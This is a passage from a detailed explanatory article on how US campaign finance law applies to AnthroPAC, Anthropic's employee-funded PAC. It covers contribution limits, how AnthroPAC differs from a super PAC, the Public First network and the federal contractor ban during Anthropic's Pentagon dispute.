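| Recipient | Before multicandidate status | After |
|---|---|---|
| A federal candidate, per election | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Another PAC that gives to candidates, per year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
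| A party's state and local committees combined, per year | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| A national party committee, per year | $44,300 | $15,000 |
| Each special account of a national party committee, per year | $132,900 | $45,000 |

The special accounts pay for presidential conventions, headquarters buildings, and recounts and other legal disputes.

A new PAC has the same contribution limits as an individual. More than 100 Anthropic employees paid into AnthroPAC in 2026, but at first it could give a candidate no more than any one of them could personally.

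### A promotion with a cost

Multicandidate status raises the limit on a PAC's gifts to a candidate by $1,500 per election but lowers the limit on its gifts to a national party committee by $29,300 a year, so a PAC that mainly supports parties is better off without it.

Inflation is making multicandidate status a worse trade. The 1974 law let a multicandidate committee give a candidate $5,000 per election and let an individual give $1,000. The $5,000 limit has never changed, but the limit for individuals and new PACs now rises every two years. For 2025–26 it went from $3,300 to $3,500, according to Inside Political Law, and the limit on their gifts to national party committees went from $41,300 to $44,300. If the $3,500 limit keeps growing by about 6 percent every two years, it will pass $5,000 around 2039. Unless Congress changes the law, multicandidate status would then reduce what a PAC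 can give to candidates as well as to national parties.

A PAC cannot decline multicandidate status. The FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)* explains that the new limits apply as soon as a connected PAC meets three conditions. It must have been registered for at least six months, received contributions from more than 50 people and given to at least five federal candidates. The five gifts can be of any size and can span more than one election cycle.

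The conditions make it harder for a few wealthy people to set up a PAC shortly before an election and use it to get around the limits on their own gifts. But a new PAC qualifies immediately if it is affiliated with a PAC that already has the status, for example because the same company sponsors both. The two then share one $5,000 limit per candidate, so a company can't raise that limit by setting up more PACs. Anthropic had no earlier PAC, so AnthroPAC had to wait to qualify.

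A PAC that qualifies as a multicandidate committee reports this on Form 1M, according to the FEC's *Multicandidate status*. The FEC's *Gaining multicandidate status* says the PAC must file the form only once, within 10 days of qualifying. It must also notify each candidate it gives to of its status in writing, and some PACs print this notice on their checks. Without the notice, a campaign could not easily tell whether it was allowed to keep all of a $5,000 check from a PAC.

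### What the limits meant for AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on April 3, 2026, so the committee could not qualify before October 3, a month before the election. It had almost certainly met the other two conditions by then. If so, its Form 1M was due by October 13.

Until October 3, AnthroPAC could give a candidate only $3,500 per election, and its gifts were consistent with that limit. Transformer lists $198,250 in contributions to 81 candidates as of December 1.

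| Total given to the candidate | Number of candidates | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 1 | $7,500 |
| $3,500 | 25 | $87,500 |
| $2,500 | 22 | $55,000 |
| $2,000 | 9 | $18,000 |
| $1,500 | 10 | $15,000 |
| $1,000 or $1,250 | 14 | $15,250 |

Twenty-five candidates got exactly $3,500, and only Senator James Risch of Idaho got more. Three of the 25, Representatives Rob Wittman, Bill Huizenga and Tom Emmer, reached $3,500 in two payments. AnthroPAC seems to have given them a smaller amount first, then added enough to reach the limit.

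The limit applies to each election separately, the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so AnthroPAC could in principle have given a candidate $7,000 over a primary and a general election. But it started late, and its first dated gifts to parties and other PACs are from June 29, when many states had already held their primaries. Once a primary is over, a PAC may contribute toward it only to help the candidate pay off debts from that race.

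AnthroPAC didn't have enough money to give all 81 candidates the $7,000 maximum. That would have cost $567,000, and it had raised $403,937 by October 14. The legal limit made no difference for most of the candidates, because AnthroPAC gave them less than $3,500 each.

Almost all the recipients were already members of Congress. Eighteen were senators whose terms last until 2029 or 2031, including Chuck Schumer, Adam Schiff and Tim Sheehy. Together they received $55,000, more than a quarter of the money given to candidates. These gifts could do little to affect who won in November 2026, so AnthroPAC probably made them for another reason, such as building relationships with senators who will vote on AI laws.

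A gift counts toward the candidate's next election unless the donor chooses otherwise. AnthroPAC's $3,500 gift to Schumer would therefore normally count toward the 2028 primary. As a multicandidate committee, AnthroPAC could give him another $1,500 for that primary and $5,000 for the general election.

Employees' personal gifts to a few candidates were much larger than anything AnthroPAC could give them. Transformer lists $263,000 from Anthropic employees to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress and $202,199 to Scott Wiener's. Each sum is more than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates combined, and AnthroPAC's list includes neither Bores nor Wiener.

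### The $7,500 for Risch

The $7,500 that Transformer lists for Risch, in two payments, is harder to explain. Before October 3, AnthroPAC could give him at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. After that date, it could give him up to $5,000 per election, including anything it had already given for that election. So the $7,500 can't all have been for the general election.

AnthroPAC may have stayed within the law by giving $2,500 toward debts from Risch's May primary and then, once it had multicandidate status, $5,000 for the general election. Part of the money could also have been for a later race. The second payment may instead have replaced or corrected the first, in which case Risch received less than $7,500. If AnthroPAC made both payments before October 3 and both were for the 2026 elections, it exceeded the limit by at least $500, and the campaign would have had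 to return the excess.

Transformer's list gives only the combined amount, without dates or the election each payment was for, so it does not settle the question.

### Parties and other PACs

AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that support congressional candidates: the Democratic Senatorial and Congressional Campaign Committees (DSCC and DCCC) and their Republican counterparts (NRSC and NRCC). The list includes no contributions to the Democratic or Republican National Committee, each of which has a separate limit.

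The amount is surprising because the $15,000 limit did not yet apply to AnthroPAC, which could still give each committee $44,300. It made all four gifts between June 29 and September 25. One likely reason for the amount is custom. Established corporate PACs are usually multicandidate committees, which can give at most $15,000, so party fundraisers may ask them for that much. Another likely reason is cost, since four gifts of $44,300 would have totaled $177,200, or 44 percent of everything AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October.

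Another $63,500 went to 16 other committees. Six of them got $5,000 each, the most one PAC may give another in a year. They include the Congressional Black Caucus PAC, the New Democrat Coalition Action Fund and the House Conservatives Fund, which each support a group of like-minded or similar members of Congress.

Most of the rest appear to be leadership PACs, which politicians set up to support other candidates. A leadership PAC is separate from the politician's campaign and has its own limit, so a donor can give to both. AnthroPAC often gave these committees $3,500, although the law allowed $5,000. It may have treated $3,500 as its standard large gift.

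AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to the Laurel Lee Victory Fund. Politicians usually give names like this to joint fundraising committees, which collect money and divide it between a campaign and other committees. If the fund is one, some or all of the $3,500 may have gone to Representative Laurel Lee's campaign, which would make Lee the 82nd candidate AnthroPAC supported.

Fongress PAC appears twice on Transformer's list, for $3,500 on August 25 and $3,500 on September 18. If it is an ordinary PAC and kept both payments, AnthroPAC gave it $2,000 more than the annual limit allows. But the second payment could have replaced a check that was lost or never cashed. AnthroPAC's accounts are weak evidence for this, because the listed gifts add up to slightly more than AnthroPAC's total spending through October 14. Without one of the Fongress payments, the gifts would total $318,250, leaving $3,419 for other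 expenses.

### The money left in October

AnthroPAC had spent $321,669 by October 14 and had $82,268 left, about a fifth of what it had raised. About three-fifths of the gifts on Transformer's list went to candidates, and AnthroPAC split the rest almost evenly between the party committees and other PACs.

The totals stop 20 days before the election, and later spending belongs in a report due in early December. Transformer's list of gifts to candidates is dated December 1, but it matches the October spending so closely that it probably comes from the same earlier reports. If so, it leaves out any gifts made just before the election.

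AnthroPAC had enough money to give more to the candidates who had received $3,500 for the general election, and the higher limit that came with multicandidate status allowed it. Giving another $1,500 to all 25 of them would have cost only $37,500.

### Advertising of its own

A connected PAC may also make independent expenditures. An older FEC brochure says that a connected PAC can use the money it collects for both contributions and expenditures. The FEC's *Coordinated Communications and Independent Expenditures* (2007) states that there is no limit on independent spending.

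In October, AnthroPAC could therefore have spent its entire $82,268 on advertisements for one Senate candidate, but could have given that candidate at most $5,000 directly for the general election.

The money would still have to come from capped contributions, and the "paid for by" notice would have to name Anthropic.

Transformer lists no independent expenditures by AnthroPAC. Almost everything AnthroPAC spent through October 14 went to gifts, so it could have bought little or no advertising by then.

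## What a super PAC is, and why AnthroPAC is not one

A super PAC can accept contributions of any size, including from companies, and use them to buy the same kind of advertising that AnthroPAC can, but it may not give money to any candidate. AnthroPAC gave to 81 candidates in 2026, so it is not a super PAC.

Congress never passed a law creating super PACs. They came out of two court rulings and an FEC opinion, all from 2010.

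### From a film to the first super PACs

In January 2008 Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, released a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for president. It wanted to pay to offer the film on cable television. But a 2002 law barred corporations and unions from using their own money for broadcasts that named a federal candidate shortly before an election, so Citizens United sued the FEC.

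In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the group, striking down both the limits on these broadcasts and the 1947 ban on independent expenditures by companies.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion started from *Buckley*, the 1976 case that had distinguished gifts to candidates from independent spending. Under *Buckley*, the government could restrict political money to prevent corruption or the appearance of it. Kennedy defined corruption narrowly, as an exchange of money for official favors, and wrote that influence over politicians or access to them was not enough. Independent spending is, by definition, not arranged with a candidate, so Kennedy saw no exchange. He concluded that it does not corrupt, even when a company pays for it, and that the government therefore had no good reason to ban it.

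The government had argued that companies could already speak through connected PACs. Kennedy answered that a connected PAC is a separate association, so its speech is not the company's own. He added that these PACs are expensive to run and heavily regulated, and that fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had one.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought connected PACs were a good solution. They help ensure that the people paying for a political message agree with it, and they keep managers from spending stockholders' money on the managers' own politics. AnthroPAC only partly has the first advantage, since its donors decide whether to give, but not which candidates get the money.

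*Citizens United* left the ban on company gifts to candidates in place. It covered what companies and groups could spend, but not what a group could collect from others. Two months later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took up limits on collecting money in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010). SpeechNow.org was a small association that planned to take money only from individuals and spend it only on independent expenditures. One supporter, Fred Young, wanted to give $110,000, but the law capped a person's gifts to a political committee at $5,000 a year.

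All nine judges sided with SpeechNow.org. They reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, then giving money to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either, so the cap had no purpose. But they upheld the requirement that the group register with the FEC and disclose its donors. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision on the cap.

That reasoning does not free AnthroPAC's donors from the $5,000 cap, because AnthroPAC is the kind of PAC that gives to candidates. The Supreme Court upheld the cap for such PACs in *California Medical Association v. FEC* (1981), because donors could otherwise use a PAC to get around the limits on their own gifts. Justice Harry Blackmun, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that he would decide differently for a committee that made only independent expenditures, which is the kind of committee SpeechNow.org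 later was.

SpeechNow.org had not planned to take company money, so its case left open whether such a group could. A Democratic group called Commonsense Ten asked the FEC whether it could accept unlimited gifts from companies and unions as well as from people. *Citizens United* had let companies spend as much as they liked on their own independent advertising, and *SpeechNow* had removed the cap on gifts to groups that did only that. In *Advisory Opinion 2010-11*, issued that July, the FEC combined the two rulings and found no basis for stopping companies from giving such groups money. The legal name for these groups is still "independent expenditure-only committees", but reporters soon settled on "super PACs".

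### Does independent spending corrupt?

The case for super PACs depends on Kennedy's premise that independent spending does not corrupt.

The distinction between contributions and independent spending has some merit. A campaign can spend a $5,000 check on whatever it needs most, but it doesn't control an outside group's advertisements, which may be useless or embarrassing. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Buckley* in 1976, adding that spending a candidate did not help plan is less likely to be payment for a promise.

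Stevens replied in his dissent that selling access to a politician differs from selling a vote only in degree. A candidate can also notice who paid for an advertising campaign without having helped plan it.

The critics' best evidence includes a case that Kennedy himself had decided a year earlier. A West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million in damages. While Massey prepared its appeal, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. He spent nearly all of it independently of Benjamin's campaign. Benjamin won, and later joined a three-to-two majority that threw out the verdict. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court that the risk of bias was so great that Benjamin should have stepped aside.

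In *Citizens United*, Kennedy wrote that *Caperton* concerned a litigant's right to a fair judge, and that the remedy was to remove the judge from the case, not to ban the spending. The distinction is legally fair, since nobody expects legislators to be neutral. But if $3 million of independent spending could sway a judge, it's hard to see why it could never sway a senator.

A Montana case gave the justices a chance to reconsider the premise. The state had banned company spending on elections in 1912, after mining companies had come to dominate its politics, and its supreme court upheld the ban because of that history. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012) without hearing argument. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters that Montana's experience cast serious doubt on the premise. The majority answered that *Citizens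 United* had settled the matter.

Prosecutors have also treated a gift to a super PAC as a possible bribe. In 2015 they charged Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey with doing favors for Salomon Melgen, an eye doctor, in return for bribes. These allegedly included $600,000 that Melgen had given to a super PAC, originally called Commonsense Ten, for use in the New Jersey race. The defense argued that after *Citizens United* such a gift could not be a bribe, but the judge rejected that argument. The jury deadlocked in 2017, and the judge then acquitted both men of the charges tied to political gifts, for lack of evidence of a bargain.

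The premise also assumes that the spending is independent. Under FEC rules, an advertisement usually counts as coordinated if it has certain content, such as naming a House candidate to voters in the district within 90 days of the election, and the campaign was involved in certain ways, such as by asking for it. Using information that a campaign has made public generally doesn't count as involvement, so campaigns use their own websites to post messages they would like super PACs to run. In *Advisory Opinion 2024-01*, the FEC told a Texas group that it could plan door-to-door canvassing with candidates, because the rules on coordinated advertising do not cover canvassing.

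Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) applies the critics' case to AI. The center, which favors tighter campaign finance rules, counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms. It argues that super PAC money can determine who is able to run a serious campaign and whether the winner later supports a bill the donors oppose. It says the AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections while Congress was considering how to regulate it.

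Most of this is about influence, which Kennedy had already said was not corruption, so the two sides are partly arguing about what corruption means. A critic who shows that lawmakers listen more closely to big spenders can still lose in court.

Super PAC money often fails to win elections, as the 2026 results show. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. A week earlier, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. But a super PAC can also influence people it spends no money on. A member of Congress who has watched one spend millions against a colleague may vote more carefully on AI bills, and election results would not show this.

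It is plausible that independent spending is usually less corrupting than a direct gift of the same size. But the courts have assumed that it never corrupts, which is very hard to reconcile with *Caperton*. This matters much more for what Anthropic's employees have done with the rest of their political money than for AnthroPAC's own gifts, which are small, capped and go straight to candidates.

### Why AnthroPAC cannot open an unlimited account

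A PAC that gives to candidates might also want to accept unlimited contributions, keeping them in a separate bank account from its capped ones. The National Defense PAC, a nonconnected PAC led by retired rear admiral James Carey, asked the FEC for permission to do this in 2010. The commissioners could not agree on an answer, so the PAC sued.

In *Carey v. FEC* (2011), a federal district judge in Washington sided with the PAC. The PAC could already give to candidates from capped contributions, and it could have set up a second committee as a super PAC. The judge saw no reason to require a second committee when two separate bank accounts would keep unlimited money away from candidates just as well. Each account had to pay its fair share of the PAC's overhead. The FEC settled the case and announced in October 2011 that any nonconnected PAC could use the same arrangement. PACs with both accounts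 became known as hybrid PACs or Carey committees.

If a hybrid PAC receives $1 million from one donor, it can put $5,000 in its limited account, which can give to candidates, and the other $995,000 in its unlimited account, which can pay only for independent spending and overhead.

Not every court has accepted separate bank accounts as proof that a committee is independent. In *Vermont Right to Life Committee v. Sorrell* (2014), a case about state elections, the federal appeals court in New York considered two committees that shared staff and made decisions together. One gave to candidates, and the other said it only spent independently. The court held that keeping the money apart was not enough to make the second committee independent, because the same people knew the candidates' plans and decided how to spend both funds. The same concern is reasonable for hybrid PACs.

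The connected PAC of Stop This Insanity, a small nonprofit corporation, sought the same freedom in *Stop This Insanity, Inc. Employee Leadership Fund v. FEC* (2014). It wanted an account that could accept unlimited contributions for independent spending, and it wanted to ask the general public to contribute.

The D.C. Circuit, which had also decided *SpeechNow*, refused. It pointed out that the sponsor did not need its connected PAC for this. After *Citizens United*, the corporation could spend its own money on independent advertising and ask anyone to help pay for it, or work through a super PAC. Congress had created connected PACs as an exception for companies when they could do neither.

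The judges were also concerned about disclosure. A sponsor does not have to report the overhead it pays for a connected PAC. A connected PAC with an unlimited account could therefore have raised money like a super PAC while its sponsor paid its overhead, and the public would have seen the PAC's donors and advertisements but not the size of that subsidy.

The court could arguably have fixed this problem more narrowly by letting the PAC open the account as long as the sponsor reported the overhead. But the FEC would have had to write new rules for that, and the sponsor already had other ways to do what it wanted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2015.

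AnthroPAC therefore can't become a hybrid PAC. If it could, Dario Amodei could give $1 million to its unlimited account, and Anthropic could pay the staff who spent it without reporting those payments to the FEC.

### The two forms side by side

| | AnthroPAC, a connected PAC | A super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money it may take | People and other PACs | People, companies, unions and other PACs |
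| Cap on one person's gifts | $5,000 a year | None |
| Gifts to a candidate | Up to $5,000 per election once it is a multicandidate committee | None |
| Independent advertising | No limit | No limit |
| Advertising planned with a candidate | Allowed, but counts as a gift to the candidate | Banned |
| Whom it may ask for money | Stockholders, executive and administrative staff and their families at any time; other employees twice a year | Anyone who may lawfully give |
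| Who controls it | Anthropic | Its organizers, who may not be federal candidates |
| Who pays the overhead | Anthropic, without reporting the cost | Usually the super PAC, which reports it |
| Name | Must include "Anthropic PBC" | Almost anything the organizers like |

Foreign nationals may not give to either form.

For a company, the most important tradeoff is between raising large sums and giving money directly to candidates. A super PAC can raise enough from one donor to pay for a whole advertising campaign, but it can't contribute to a senator's campaign. AnthroPAC can make such contributions, but only in small amounts.

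The naming difference in the last row makes super PACs harder to follow in the news. Readers can tell whose PAC "Anthropic PBC Political Action Committee" is, but they can't tell from names such as "Public First", "Think Big" and "Leading the Future" who is paying.

### One donor, two committees

Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave to both kinds of committee in 2026. Transformer lists Leike among AnthroPAC's $5,000 donors, so Leike could give AnthroPAC nothing more that year. On June 8, Leike also made a legal contribution of $400,000, 80 times as large, to a super PAC called Public First.

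Public First, a super PAC, is easy to confuse with Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit it is tied to. Anthropic itself gave the nonprofit $40 million, which Anthropic (2026) says cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Employees' gifts to the super PAC carry no such restriction, because super PACs exist to influence elections.

The super PAC Public First received $3,410,150 from April through June, nearly all of it from eight people (*Report of Receipts and Disbursements*, 2026).

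| Donors' employer | Number of donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | $3,154,900 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | $250,000 |
| OpenAI | 1 | $5,000 |
| Not listed, because the gifts were small | Unknown | $250 |

Amodei made the largest gift, $1 million, on May 4. Another Anthropic employee gave $999,900 in June, which brought that person's total for the year to exactly $1 million. Anthropic's staff supplied about 93 percent of the money.

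Under the $5,000 cap, the same six people could have given AnthroPAC at most $30,000 in 2026. To raise $3,154,900, AnthroPAC would need 631 people to give the maximum, and it had 51 such donors by mid-October.

Public First bought no advertising that quarter. It gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, another super PAC, which supports Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. A transfer of that size is legal because there is no cap on gifts to a super PAC from people or other committees, so AnthroPAC could in principle have given Public First all its money.

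Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a site that tracks technology companies' political spending, describes a network of three super PACs. Public First is the lead committee, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans. The page lists $23.3 million in independent spending across 14 races, about two-thirds of it in support of Democrats. It lists only $12.9 million raised, probably because it omits some or all transfers within the network. For example, Axios reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC got nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter.

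More than half of the network's spending, $13.2 million, supported one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost the primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher. Neither AnthroPAC nor any one employee could have given Bores's campaign more than $3,500 for that primary. A few employees could spend large sums to support a candidate only through a super PAC.

Public First's network is much smaller than Leading the Future's, which wants lighter AI regulation. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, according to 金融界's *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The report lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $12.5 million from each of the firm's two founders, $25 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity.

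These gifts add up to $100.1 million, well over the stated total. If the firm's $50 million already includes the founders' $25 million, the gifts come to $75.1 million, which fits the stated total. The $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised by the end of 2025 is harder to match with the June figure. It probably included pledges, or money that went to other groups in the network.

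Axios reports that Leading the Future also sent $10 million each to the committees Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June, while Public First had about $494,000.

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October, about half a percent of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by June. Marc Andreessen's $12.5 million alone equals 2,500 gifts to AnthroPAC at the $5,000 maximum. Even if every eligible Anthropic employee gave the maximum, AnthroPAC would struggle to compete with a super PAC that has a few very rich donors.

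### How AnthroPAC came to be called a super PAC

Seoul Shinmun and some other outlets mistakenly called AnthroPAC a super PAC. The mistake is easy to make, but it misleads readers. It suggests that AnthroPAC can take unlimited money, possibly from Anthropic itself, and obscures the fact that AnthroPAC gives directly to members of Congress.

People who call AnthroPAC a super PAC are probably confusing it with the Public First network. By the time Anthropic registered AnthroPAC in April 2026, American reporters had been writing about Anthropic and super PACs for weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), published on February 19, describes a political action committee "backed by Anthropic PBC" that was spending $450,000 to help Bores. That committee belonged to Public First Action's Democratic arm. A reader who saw that story, and six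 weeks later saw that Anthropic had formed a PAC, could easily assume they were the same committee.

The phrase stayed in use after April. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About* (Houghtaling, New Republic, 2026) refers to super PACs backed by Anthropic that were spending on a House race in Ohio. This loosely describes groups outside the company and isn't a mistake about AnthroPAC. But "Anthropic-backed super PAC" and "Anthropic's PAC" look very similar in a headline, and probably even more similar in translation.

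The term's familiarity may also explain the mistake. South Korea's Political Funds Act bars companies and other organizations from making political donations, so Korean readers have no local equivalent of a corporate PAC. Many of them will know the word 슈퍼팩 ("super PAC") from coverage of American presidential elections, and a reporter or translator could have picked it without checking the legal difference.

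Language is not much of an excuse, though, because another Korean outlet got it right. *앤스로픽 직원, 3분기 25만달러 기부…공화 50.6%·민주 49.4%* (김, 2026), in the business daily Herald Business, described AnthroPAC as a PAC funded by employees, gave the $5,000 annual cap, and explained that donors' names become public through FEC filings. It also reported that Anthropic could not put its own money into the PAC but had separately given $40 million to Public First Action.

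Several American outlets, including Bloomberg Government, The Hill and the Washington Examiner, had also got the legal form right when Anthropic registered the committee.

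## Could Anthropic have paid for a super PAC itself?

Anthropic almost certainly could not have paid for a super PAC with its own money when it began spending on politics in 2026. It had signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and companies that sell to the federal government are barred from giving to super PACs. Most other American companies can give unlimited amounts. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, gave to the super PAC Leading the Future.

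That conclusion holds only if Anthropic was still a contractor in 2026 and the ban on contributions from contractors covers super PACs. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit, Public First Action. The ban covers a gift to a nonprofit if the gift is meant for elections.

### The ban and its exception

Congress first barred federal contractors from giving to campaigns in 1940. The current ban, *Contributions by Government contractors* (52 U.S.C. 30119), applies to any person or company that sells services, goods, land or buildings to a federal agency for money that Congress has appropriated. A contractor may not contribute "directly or indirectly" to a party, committee or candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use", and nobody may knowingly ask a contractor for such a contribution.

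Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Contractors*, the ban starts when negotiations begin or when the agency asks for proposals, whichever comes first. It ends when the work is complete or the negotiations are over, whichever comes later. A company bidding for federal work in March therefore can't give to a super PAC that month, even if it loses the bid in June.

Only a direct contract with the federal government makes a company a federal contractor. Anthropic would not become one just because an agency used Claude through software it had bought from another company. The ban also does not cover state and local elections.

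The statute makes an express exception for connected PACs, so a contractor may set one up, run it and ask for contributions to it under the same rules as any other company. Anthropic may therefore pay AnthroPAC's overhead while working for the Pentagon. The regulation also lets a contractor's stockholders, officers and employees give their own money, so Dario Amodei could give $1 million to a super PAC even though Anthropic could not contribute to it.

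People who contract with the government as individuals do not have this freedom. A consultant who works alone for a federal agency may not give a candidate $50 from personal savings, although the consultant's spouse may.

### *Wagner v. FEC*

Three individual contractors challenged the ban in 2011. Wendy Wagner was a law professor whom a federal agency had hired to write a report on science and regulation. Lawrence Brown and Jan Miller had retired from the US Agency for International Development and gone back to work there under contract. All three argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech and treated them worse than similar people, such as the executives of corporate contractors.

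By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2015, Wagner and Brown had finished their contracts and could give again, so only Miller's claim was left. All eleven judges sided with the FEC.

In *Wagner v. Federal Election Commission*, Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2015) applied the test for limits on contributions, which is easier for the government to pass than the test for limits on independent spending. The ban had to serve an important purpose and fit that purpose closely. Garland found that it helps prevent officials from trading contracts for campaign money and helps ensure that people get and keep government work on merit. On merit, he quoted an 1882 decision about federal employees, which warned that good workers could lose their jobs for refusing to give while poor ones kept theirs by giving generously.

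The plaintiffs also pointed to gaps in the law, including connected PACs. According to LexBlog, the court answered that Congress need not restrict as much speech as it could. Congress could target only the contractor's own money, where the danger of a corrupt bargain is greatest. That answer is legally sound, but the gap is still large. A senator who gets a check from "Anthropic PBC Political Action Committee" knows which contractor is behind it, so the main safeguard is the check's small size.

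*Wagner* doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have given to a super PAC. The plaintiffs were individuals who told the court they had no interest in giving to super PACs, and the judges left that question open.

### What happens to contractors that give anyway

The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* explicitly applies the ban to super PACs and adds that contractors may not pay for independent expenditures of their own. In the agency's view, the freedom companies won in *Citizens United* does not extend to federal contractors.

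The construction company Suffolk gave $200,000 in 2015 to Priorities USA Action, a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton. Suffolk had an Army contract for work on a vehicle depot at West Point, but argued that federal work was only a "small fraction" of its business. The FEC rejected this defense in *MUR 7099* (2017), because a company with any federal contract is a contractor. (A MUR, or "matter under review", is an FEC enforcement case.) Suffolk paid a $34,000 fine, apparently the first for a contractor's gift to a super PAC, according to Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Fines Government Contractor that Gave Hillary Clinton Super PAC $200,000*.

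AshBritt, a disaster cleanup company in Florida, gave $500,000 to the pro-Trump super PAC America First Action in April 2018, one day after the Pentagon added $459,675 to one of its contracts. AshBritt said the money belonged to its chairman, Randal Perkins, and that it had charged the check to his personal account with the company, but it produced no documents to prove this. The FEC treated the money as AshBritt's in *MUR 7450 (AshBritt, Inc.)* (2021) because it came from a company account. The $125,000 fine, which also covered a $25,000 gift to another super PAC, was the largest to date for breaking the contractor ban, according to Political Law Briefing.

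Marathon Petroleum broke the rule by accident. Wiley Rein's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company For Super PAC Contributions* (2022) explains that the company's lawyers approved gifts to two super PACs without knowing that an office in Detroit was selling $1 million of jet fuel to the Pentagon. Marathon asked for its money back, but the FEC fined it anyway. The settlement in the FEC's *MUR 7843 (Marathon Petroleum Company LP)* (2022) lists two gifts of $500,000, while Wiley Rein counts a third.

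The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reports another case, in which the Hamilton Company gave a super PAC $300,000 during the 2020 elections.

| Contractor | Gifts to super PACs | Fine | Fine as a share of the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% |
| AshBritt | $525,000 | $125,000 | 24% |
| Marathon Petroleum | $1,000,000 | $85,000 | 9% |
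| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% |

At these rates, an illegal $20 million gift from Anthropic would have led to a fine of $1.7 million to $4.8 million, which the company could easily afford. Bad publicity and the risk of prosecution are stronger deterrents. The FEC can refer a "knowing and willful" violation to the Justice Department.

Some contractors escape punishment. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) found that the FEC was likely to dismiss a case if the gift was less than $25,000. The FEC also dropped a case against a tire company whose only federal business was three small sales. Neither would have helped a company with a large Pentagon contract that wanted to give $20 million.

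A company might also keep its federal contracts and its political giving in separate corporations. In 2014 the FEC dismissed a complaint about super PAC gifts from a parent company whose subsidiary was a contractor, according to the National Law Review. Marathon said that an affiliate without a federal contract could lawfully have made the gifts from its own revenue. Anthropic could have tried something similar, but a dismissal gives a company much less protection than a rule or a court decision.

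Anthropic could also have challenged the ban in court. Marathon argued that the ban could not constitutionally apply to gifts to super PACs, but it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. Wiley Rein considers the question open. The Supreme Court has held that independent spending can't corrupt, so it is hard to see how a contractor's gift to a group that only spends independently could buy a contract. But the government could rely on the other reason in *Wagner*, keeping public work based on merit. A contractor might feel pressure to support a super PAC that helps the party in power, even without an explicit bargain. The outcome is uncertain, and *Wagner* took almost four years, so a lawsuit filed in early 2026 would probably not have helped Anthropic before the November elections.

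### Was Anthropic still a contractor?

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. The company made its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, registered AnthroPAC in April and announced its second gift in July. Between the two gifts, the government tried to stop using Anthropic's products.

In the dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally uses for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued in March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic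 Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

None of this ended Anthropic's contractor status immediately. A contractor stays under the ban until it has finished the work, and Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

- **February 12:** Anthropic announced its first gift 15 days before Hegseth's order, when it was clearly a contractor.
- **April 3:** It registered AnthroPAC five weeks into the handover.
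- **July 21:** It announced its second gift about five weeks before the handover was due to end.

The July date is the least certain. If the Pentagon had formally ended the contract by then, and Anthropic had no other federal contracts or negotiations under way, the ban no longer applied. But the Suffolk case shows that even a minor contract with another agency would have kept it in force.

The courts then split over the Pentagon's label, which rested on two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain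 risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

If the label eventually causes Anthropic to lose all its federal work, the company will be free to give super PACs as much as it likes. The ban would return as soon as Anthropic started negotiating a new federal contract.

### The gifts to Public First Action

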